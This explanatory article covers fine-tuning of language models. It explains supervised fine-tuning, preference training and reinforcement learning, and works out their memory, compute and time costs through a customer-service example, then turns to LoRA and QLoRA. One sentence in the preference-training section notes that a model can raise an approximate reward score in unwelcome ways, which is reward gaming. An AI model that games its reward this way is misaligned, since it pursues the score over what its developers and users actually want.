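# Fine-tuning for task-specific model behaviour: its time and compute costs, and the alternatives

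## What fine-tuning is and how it became standard

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on examples of a particular task. Developers of language models use it to turn a general predictor of text into a system that sorts documents, answers questions or writes in a required style. The earlier training, called pretraining, happens once and uses a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model and needs far less data. For several years from 2018, it was the standard way to make a language model do a specific job.

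### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The computation depends on the model's weights (or parameters), which are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 8.03 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to the model descriptions in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Most of its weights are in 32 layers, stages of computation that run one after another.

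Activations are the numbers that the layers compute while they process a text. The weights are the same whatever the input, whereas the activations are new each time: for every token, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B hands 4,096 of them to the next. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, wrote the whole of it in three lines:

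$$h_0 = UW_e + W_p$$

$$h_l = \mathrm{block}(h_{l-1}), \quad l = 1, \dots, n$$

$$P(u) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_n W_e^{\top})$$

$U$ stands for the input tokens. The matrix $W_e$ holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, so the first line replaces each input token with its row and adds $W_p$, which encodes the token's position. Each block, or layer, then updates the activations $h$. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the result for each token separately. The last line compares the final activations with every row of $W_e$ to score each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Later models differ in the details but keep this outline. To write an answer, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

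Training adds a backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and works from the last layer to the first, computing for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The gradient is the full list of these rates of change.

### From a pretrained model to an adapted one

Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 15 trillion tokens (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2025). A model with only this training continues text, which may or may not mean answering a question. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush, but the form of their replies differed. The largest pretrained Llama 3.1 model ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a definition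 of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The trained model that one starts from is the base model. (Lambert and many others keep that name for a model with pretraining only, but a developer may just as well start from one that somebody else has already tuned.)

A company might want an 8-billion-parameter open model to answer its customers briefly and formally. Its staff have assembled 5,000 example answers of about 1,000 tokens each, including the customer's message and the order details that precede the answer. The set therefore holds about 5 million tokens, roughly one three-millionth of the text in Llama-3.1-8B's pretraining. The company would probably start with a model that can already hold a conversation. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leads the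 7-to-9-billion class with 152.4 million downloads, and seven of the ten most downloaded models in that class have "Instruct" in their names. Such a model can answer a customer's question without further training, but its answers might be too long and too friendly for this company.

### One step of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers. Say that a customer has asked about a late parcel, and that the company's answer begins "Your order left our warehouse on Monday." The training software joins message and answer into one sequence and runs a forward pass, which yields a set of probabilities at every position. Where the answer begins, the base model might give 60% to "Hi" and 5% to "Your". The example has "Your", so the loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, or about 3.0. At a probability of 50% it would be 0.69,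 and at 100% it would be zero. The loss for the whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is everything before the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before position $t$. Pretraining uses the same loss over all the text. In fine-tuning, the sum usually leaves out the prompt so that the model is not trained to predict what customers write. This is the default in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training tool, when the data keep prompt and answer separate.

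In this kind of training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. One forward pass can therefore score every token of the answer. For the same reason, this training never tests how the model would continue after a poor start of its own.

The backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss, and the software changes the weights. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, give the standard rule:

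$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

In this formula $t$ counts training steps, $J$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta J$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. After the update, the probability of "Your" might rise from 5% to 6%, while the combined probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. The software averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each update. With batches of 32, the size that Radford and colleagues used for most tasks, one pass over the company's 5,000 examples takes 157 updates. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model that Lambert cites, used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining but only 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning, because a small dataset and a good starting point both favour small changes.

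Full fine-tuning can change any of the model's weights. AMD's *Conceptual overview of fine-tuning LLMs* (2026) writes the result as $W + \Delta W$, the old weights plus an update, and the update has as many entries as the model has weights. For the company, 5 million tokens of text would determine 8 billion small changes. The loss has no term for brevity or formality, so the model learns these qualities only from the example answers, along with any other habit the answers share. If the staff always ended their answers with the shop's opening hours, training would make the model more likely to do the same.

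### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers to imitate, whereas preference training needs only judgements that one answer is better than another, which people can often give more easily than they can write a good answer. In the classic setup, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write its own answers, scores each one as a whole, and shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert stresses that this method works on complete responses, while supervised fine-tuning works token by token, and that it also provides examples of what to avoid. Because the score only approximates what people want, a model can raise it in unwelcome ways. Trainers commonly counter this by maximising the reward minus a penalty, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\left[\pi(y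 \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is penalised. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and computes a loss directly from the pairs of answers. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the result of the check can serve as the reward. All these methods change weights through backward passes, so they are also fine-tuning. Lambert considers preference training with a reward model far more costly than supervised fine-tuning.

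### From one model per task to general conduct

Before 2018, researchers built most language systems for a single task. They trained each model from scratch on a large labelled dataset, which took days of computing, and typically reused only pretrained word vectors in the first layer. Howard and Ruder replaced this with a three-stage method called ULMFiT. They pretrained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, fine-tuned it on text from the target task, then added a classifier and fine-tuned again on labelled examples. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples did as well as training from scratch on 1,000. When the model had also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it did as well as training from scratch on 10,000. To work around catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities under new training, Howard and Ruder first fine-tuned only the last layer, then included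 one more layer after each pass over the data.

Radford and colleagues applied the idea to the transformer, the layered design described above, in the same year. They pretrained a 12-layer model on some 7,000 unpublished books and added little more than one output layer per task. The tuned copies beat the best earlier systems, some of them designed for a single task, on 9 of 12 tasks, and three passes over the data were enough in most cases. But on a test of logical inference with only 2,490 training examples, the model scored 56%, below an older system's 61.7%. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reached 70.1% on that test with a model of 340 million weights, and set new records on eleven tasks. Their procedure became standard in the field. Every task started from the same pretrained weights, all the weights could change, and each task ended up with its own tuned model. Devlin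 and colleagues called fine-tuning at that size "relatively inexpensive" and reported that it took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

These tasks came with datasets and right answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would follow whatever instruction a user typed. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. A good prompt therefore recovered only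 part of the gain on a model of that period. A separate group who had produced none of the training data showed much the same preferences, which suggests that the contractors weren't just favouring habits they had put into the data.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did worse on customers' prompts than GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' far smaller set of demonstrations. The demonstrations worked better because they were closer to the intended use. The public collections focused on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

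Researchers disagree about how few examples are enough. The *LIMA* paper, which Lambert quotes, argued that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later tuning mostly selects a format, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert rejects this as a general account because harder abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, keep improving with much more training, although a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on some narrow tests. For the customer-service company, 5,000 good examples is a reasonable number on either view, because brevity and formality are matters of style.

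An 8-billion-parameter model has more than twenty times the weights of the larger BERT, and under the 2018 pattern each new task means training, storing and serving another full copy. Three alternatives avoid this, and they fit the scheme in *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which sorts ways of adapting a model by what each one changes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, trains only a small set of weights and leaves most or all of the original ones frozen. Prompting changes only the input, which carries instructions or examples of the wanted behaviour. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs, leaving the weights and prompt as they are.

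## What fine-tuning costs in memory, compute and time

Full fine-tuning takes memory, computation and working time, which grow in very different ways as the model or the dataset gets larger. The customer-service company, with its 8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples, is a convenient case for working out all three.

### Sixteen bytes for every parameter

Language models run on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once and have a fixed amount of their own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, which is common in data centres, has 80 GB. At 2 bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 GB, so a single H100 can run it with memory left over. Training it takes about eight times as much memory, mostly because of the optimizer, the software that turns gradients into weight changes.

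The plain update rule in the previous section multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Most trainers instead use Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, describe the rule, which amounts to three updates at every step:

$$m \leftarrow m + (1-\beta_1)(g - m)$$

$$v \leftarrow v + (1-\beta_2)(g^2 - v)$$

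$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Each arrow means that the value on the right replaces the one on the left. $g$ is the newest gradient, $m$ is an average of recent gradients and $v$ is an average of their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ (typically 0.9) and $\beta_2$ (typically 0.95 to 0.98) set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ usually keeps a weight from moving by more than about the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradients are large or small. Each step needs the averages from the step before, so both must stay in memory for the whole run.

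The precision of the numbers also affects memory and speed. In mixed-precision training, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and allow faster arithmetic. The updates use 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, because rounding to 16 bits can erase small changes. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring values in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one Adam step covers less than a tenth of that gap, so rounding would return the weight to its previous value. A 32-bit copy of the weights lets these small steps add up until they change the 16-bit version.

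Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on training very large models, added up the bill:

| Held in memory during training | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
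| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |

"ZeRO: Memory Optimizations Toward Training Trillion Parameter Models" uses the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as an example. The model's weights take up only 3 GB, but training it needs at least 24 GB, not counting activations, and the standard software of the time could not train it on a 32 GB GPU.

*SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) still use the same breakdown seven years later. *ChunkFT* (2026) counts 18 bytes per parameter because it assumes 32-bit gradients. *MegaTrain* (2026) counts a minimum of 12 bytes, or 840 GB for 70 billion parameters, because it leaves out the separate 32-bit copy. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to language models, also treats that copy as optional. By these counts, the company's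 model would need 96 to 144 GB, which is more than one H100 can hold. The newer B200s used for the experiments in *RLPE* (2026) have 180 GB each, so one could hold the whole training state of an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model would still need seven.

Training also needs memory for activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way forward, because the backward pass uses them. This memory grows with the number of layers, the width of each layer, the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), optimizer state makes up much of the total at small batch sizes, while activations can account for nearly all of it at large ones. Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at 60 GB for GPT-2 with 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens. Most trainers therefore save only a few activations and recompute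 the rest during the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, this cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation. If the company's software saves only the input to each layer, it keeps 32 × 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8.4 GB for a batch of 32 examples, and it also needs working space for the layer it is recomputing. Some spare memory is advisable too, because Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large runs fail for lack of memory when over 30% was still free but in scattered pieces.

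ZeRO fits all this in by splitting the training state across GPUs. Two H100s would each hold 64 GB of the training state for the company's model, leaving 16 GB on each for everything else. The training state of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill fourteen H100s, with no room for activations. Yang and colleagues instead keep the 32-bit numbers in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but far cheaper, and stream the layers through the GPU a few at a time. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model this way on four RTX 4090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each, in a workstation with 1 TiB of ordinary memory.

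Marek and colleagues shrink the optimizer state itself. They replace Adam with Adafactor, an older method that stores only one sum per row and one per column of each weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that means 8,192 numbers, where Adam stores 33.6 million. By training on one example at a time they also avoided storing accumulated gradients, and fully fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in roughly the memory that LoRA would need. (LoRA trains Llama-3.1-8B in about 31 GB, as measured in FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, because it needs gradients and optimizer state only for the small adapter.)

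### Six operations per parameter per token

The amount of arithmetic follows from how a model uses its weights. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass does the same amount of work twice over. It has to find how the error depends on each layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry on to the layer before. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimate the computation for training at

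$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of six. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention steps, which grows with the length of the text. In the company's case this hardly matters: by Kaplan and colleagues' formula it adds about 0.26 billion FLOPs to a forward pass of 16 billion per token, or less than 2%.

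Two passes over 5 million tokens make 10 million training tokens, so the company needs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 = 4.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No training run reaches that rate, because the GPU spends part of its time moving data. At 40% of the peak, the job takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, on one H100. DeepSeek and the Olmo 3 developers both assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour in their cost accounts, and at that price the job costs 67 cents.

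Measured speeds support the estimate. On four H100s, Yang and colleagues sustained 1.8 to 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, or 45 to 50% of the peak, for models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. On four consumer cards, a model of about the company's size processed 9,810 tokens per second, a speed at which the company's run would take 17 minutes. That speed depends on large batches, with 64 texts per card. With eight per card, which gives the company's batch size of 32, they measured 3,465 tokens per second, and the same run would take 48 minutes.

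Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data takes about three hours of H100 time, which still costs only about $6 to rent. The memory requirement is 1.1 TB however many examples the company uses, because the software must load the whole model and its optimizer state before the first training step. A small dataset reduces the computation but not the memory, which is why Marek and colleagues describe fine-tuning as "often bottlenecked by memory", whereas pretraining is usually limited by computation. LoRA mainly reduces the memory requirement. It still needs about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*.

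Computation becomes the larger concern as the dataset grows. Each additional billion training tokens adds about 33 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. In *S$^2$-MAS* (2026), a project on simulating large populations, training a 9-billion-parameter model on 200,000 examples took 3.7 hours on eight H100s. *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) describes much heavier training, with five passes over a large collection of written-out reasoning. On 64 A800 GPUs, this took 26 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 140 hours for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger run comes to almost 9,000 GPU-hours, tens of thousands of times as much as the company's job.

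### The hours around the training run

Even if 20 minutes of computing is enough, a fine-tuning project can last several weeks, and much of that time goes into preparing the data. Papers on fine-tuning tend to report GPU-hours but not the hours people spend writing and checking examples, so an estimate needs an assumption. If an employee takes five minutes to write and check each answer, 5,000 answers take 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. If the company already has good answers in its records and someone spends a minute checking each, the work takes about two weeks.

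A stronger model can write the examples instead, which makes their cost easier to measure. *SearchSkill* (2026), which trained models to use search tools, spent $416 on 27,000 requests to GPT-5.4. Supervised fine-tuning of one 7-billion-parameter model then took 1.21 hours on four GPUs, which would cost about $10 at $2 per GPU-hour. Training can take longer than data collection, however. In *R2V Agent* (2026), collecting examples through commercial models took three to six hours, and the preference training that followed took 12 to 16 hours on four H100s.

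Training usually happens more than once, because nobody can tell in advance which learning rate will work best. Marek and colleagues tried eight for each method they compared. On the company's data, eight runs would use 2 hours and 40 minutes of H100 time. Searching this way takes far more compute at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model whose larger version has 32 billion parameters, describes supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That adds up to 36,864 GPU-hours. Some of this searching may be avoidable. In pretraining experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, Marek and colleagues found that a batch size of one came close to the best loss across the whole range of learning rates they tried, while large batches did much worse when the rate was poorly chosen. The result is a reason to try small batches, though it may not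 hold for models much larger than the tiny one they tested.

Checking whether the model has improved after each promising run can take longer than the training. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trained models to compare texts, gives estimates for a single H100: 11 hours for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, 32.6 hours for direct preference optimization, and 36 to 44 hours to evaluate one model on all four tasks. Evaluation is slow partly because the model generates its answers one token at a time. The Olmo 3 team set aside about 12 hours after the 36-hour sweep to evaluate and merge the results. The company has no automatic test for a good tone, so people would have to read the answers. At two minutes each, reading 300 test answers would take ten hours, thirty times as long as the training run.

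The evaluation may also show that the data were wrong. Suppose the tuned model ends every answer with the shop's opening hours, as in the previous section. The staff would have to remove that sentence from thousands of examples, train again and read a new set of answers, and training would be by far the shortest of these steps.

Published totals for whole projects tend to leave out false starts of this kind. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, states that its GPU-hours exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and comparison experiments. The Olmo 3 team counted 56 days from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter model, but they had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Such figures are best read as the compute and time needed to repeat a run that already works,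 so a company doing this for the first time should expect to need more.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

Everything so far concerns supervised fine-tuning, where the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model must write its own, and most of what it writes serves for a single update or a few. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, a program or another model gives each a reward $r_i$, and the software compares every answer with its group:

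$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If 4 out of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a system for training coding models, drops such groups from the update, so the computation used to generate their answers is wasted.

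Writing an answer takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, against 6 for training on it. Writing is slow despite the lower count because the model produces one token at a time and must read all its weights from memory for each. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass for the same text. Software recovers some of this time by generating many answers in parallel. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour (2026) timed the first 60 steps of a GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model and found that writing the answers took 49% of the time. The share rose to 58% with longer chains of reasoning. Each update in that setup had to wait for the last answer in the batch.

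Other teams generate text and train at the same time on separate machines, and they give most of the hardware to generation because it is the larger share of the work. FlashNext-RL used three servers for generation and one for training. The Olmo 3 team used twenty for generation and eight for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from Reflection AI, reports between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs for generation for every GPU used for training.

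The rest of the cost comes from the number and length of the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That comes to 5.3 million answers, compared with 10,000 for the company's two passes over its examples. An answer could have up to 32,768 tokens at first and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and put the cost at $202,000. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training DeepSeek-R1 itself and preparing its data brought the total to $294,000, not counting the base model or the trial runs on a smaller one.

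Some studies ran both kinds of training, so their costs can be compared more directly. *DeepTrans* (2025) covers translation, and *R2-Write* (2026) covers long-form writing. The table also includes Olmo 3 and the model for Indian languages. Only figures within the same row can be safely compared, because the GPUs differ from row to row.

| Study | Supervised fine-tuning, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours |
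|---|---|---|
| *DeepTrans* | about 1 | about 2,000 |
| *R2-Write* | 40 | 580 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 36,864 (four runs) | 112,896 (a 21-day extension only) |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | about 17,205 | 763 |

The ratio for DeepTrans is extreme because its supervised stage was a short warm-up on 4,000 sentences, and because half of the 16 GPUs in the reinforcement learning stage only ran the large model that scored the translations. The extra compute for reinforcement learning does not always raise scores much. On HelloBench, a test of long writing, the 8-billion-parameter model in R2-Write scored 80.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 82.0 after reinforcement learning.

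The order is reversed in the last row because the supervised stage covered a whole curriculum, while the released reinforcement learning run stopped after 40 steps. The reversal is even clearer in *Rec-R1* (2025), a paper on product recommendation, where 210 seconds of reinforcement learning on two A100 GPUs, costing $0.48, matched the performance of supervised fine-tuning that cost $15.60, including payment for GPT-4o to write the examples. Reinforcement learning can be cheaper when the model needs little training and good examples would cost money.

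Small runs are within reach of a university group. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) lists five 80-step runs, on models with up to 4 billion parameters, that took between 8 and 18 H100-hours each. The 50-step runs in RLPE, on a 9-billion-parameter model, used five B200s for 9 to 14 hours, with two GPUs for training, one for generating answers and two for running the grading model. Longer training quickly increases the GPU-hours needed, even with small models. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) reports 720 H100-hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 960 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites 3,800 A100-hours, or about $4,500, for DeepScaleR, another reasoning model.

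The largest fine-tuning runs have quickly become more expensive, and some may now use more compute than pretraining. In late 2025, the 21-day extension of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs would have cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A year later, Reflection AI trained Beam for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, during which the model generated more than 100 million answers. If all the GPUs were busy throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for Beam's pretraining. By contrast, the $294,000 cost of DeepSeek's R1 was about a twentieth of the $5.6 million cost of training its base model.

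### How much of the complaint survives

For a company that wants to change a model's style with a few thousand examples, a fine-tuning run takes minutes, and trying eight learning rates costs little. Memory is a real constraint because it determines which machines can do the job, but it has little effect on the rent, since the company needs the machine for less than an hour. Renting sixteen H100s for a 70-billion-parameter model costs $32 an hour. It is harder to get hold of the GPUs and find someone who can make all sixteen work together. The memory requirement matters most to firms that must keep their data on their own hardware, because they have to buy the machine.

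Fine-tuning projects are also slow, mostly because of the work around the training. Some of that work is unavoidable with any method. A company that writes a prompt still needs test messages and people to read the answers. Fine-tuning adds the work of preparing thousands of examples and, whenever the requirements change, another round of correcting data, training and checking.

Tasks that call for extended reinforcement learning, such as long mathematical reasoning or coding, require a lot of computation. Storing the optimizer state in less memory does little to reduce this, because so much of the computation goes into generating answers.

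## The case for cheaper fine-tuning

Many developers avoid the cost of full fine-tuning by training fewer weights, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Combined with a compressed copy of the base model, LoRA would let the customer-service company tune its 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary graphics card.

### Why developers keep training

Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights. Once the company's model has learned to answer briefly and formally, it answers every message that way, and the staff don't have to include a page of rules and sample answers that would take up part of the input each time.

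Training can also add skills that the base model lacks. Fireworks AI, which sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning, trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to run short programs in an instruction language called Nexa VM and write out every intermediate state. Fireworks AI had invented the language, so the base model could not have seen it in pretraining. After LoRA training on 100,000 programs of up to eight instructions, the tuned models got the whole sequence right at least 99% of the time. On programs of 24 instructions, they got only about 90% right, even after Fireworks AI had broadened the training data. The tests compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the base model would do with a description of the language in its prompt.

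A model trained for a specific task can sometimes be much smaller than one that is only prompted. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained models with only 400 million parameters to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. On prompts like those in the training data, all of them were more accurate than an 8-billion-parameter model that worked from instructions alone. The small models were less reliable on other kinds of prompts, and flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%.

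O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call adapting an open model "now the dominant way language models reach production". They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for its customers, and they state this as a premise, with no count to support it. Their results help explain the demand for fine-tuning. On three of four customer tasks, it raised the graded score by 0.32 to 0.66 on scales from 0 to 1. On the fourth, the model already did well without fine-tuning. Some model developers are also training more, as Reflection AI did with Beam, and makers of coding models have their own training systems, such as FlashNext-RL.

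### From adapters to LoRA

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) froze BERT's weights and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, at two points in each layer. An adapter reduces the $d$ activations it receives to $m$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the original activations. Each adapter has $2md + d + m$ weights, or about 132,000 when $m = 64$ in the larger BERT, where $d$ is 1,024. These weights start close to zero, so at first the model behaves almost as if the adapters weren't there.

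On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT with adapters scored 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapters for each task added only 3.6% to the number of weights, so a developer could cover all nine tasks by storing 1.3 times the weights of the original model instead of nine times.

Adapters make the model slower because each has to wait for the step before it. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed a version of GPT-2 on a single 128-token text. A forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 to 25.8 with them, an increase of 21 to 30%. The increase was only 2 to 3% when the model processed 32 longer texts at once, but a live service often has to answer one short message at a time.

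Hu and colleagues therefore put the new weights beside the old ones. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ stays frozen, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$ and $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$. The developer chooses $r$, which is called the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition.

At rank 1, $A$ turns the matrix's 4,096 input activations into a single number. The model multiplies $B$, a list of 4,096 numbers, by that number and adds the result to the matrix's usual output. Training determines which inputs $A$ responds to and what $B$ adds in response. Rank 16 provides sixteen such pairs, with a total of 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

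At the start of training, $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the values in the other.

The method depends on the change a task requires being simple enough to express with a few such pairs. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, although a full update to one of the model's matrices could have a rank of 12,288.

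After training, a developer can compute $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store the result in place of $W$. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, which removes the delay that Houlsby and colleagues' adapters cause. Subtracting the product restores the base model. (The word "adapter" now also covers the trained matrices $A$ and $B$.)

### What happens to the memory

Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B takes 16 bytes of memory for each of its 8 billion weights, whereas a frozen weight takes 2, because it needs no gradient or optimizer state. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., 2025) gives the size of a rank-256 adapter for all the model's weight matrices as 0.70 billion weights, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million. At 16 bytes each, those weights need 0.7 GB of memory.

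| Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Trained weights, gradients and optimizer state | 128 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total before activations | 128 GB | about 17 GB | about 5 GB |

Almost all of the 17 GB is the base model. The same is true of GPT-3, a much larger model. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training it from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of its 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each. Activations also still take up memory because, as Sebastian Raschka points out, the backward pass has to go through the frozen network to reach the adapters in its earlier layers.

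*QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to shrink the base model too, by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Because a trained model's weights cluster around zero, QLoRA spaces these values so that roughly equal numbers of weights round to each. It also compresses the scaling constant that each block of weights needs. When memory use briefly peaks, its optimizer can move data out of GPU memory to keep the run from stopping.

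Weights this coarse can't represent the small changes made in fine-tuning. LoRA avoids this problem by keeping them frozen and updating only the adapter, at higher precision. The software expands the frozen weights to 16 bits for each calculation.

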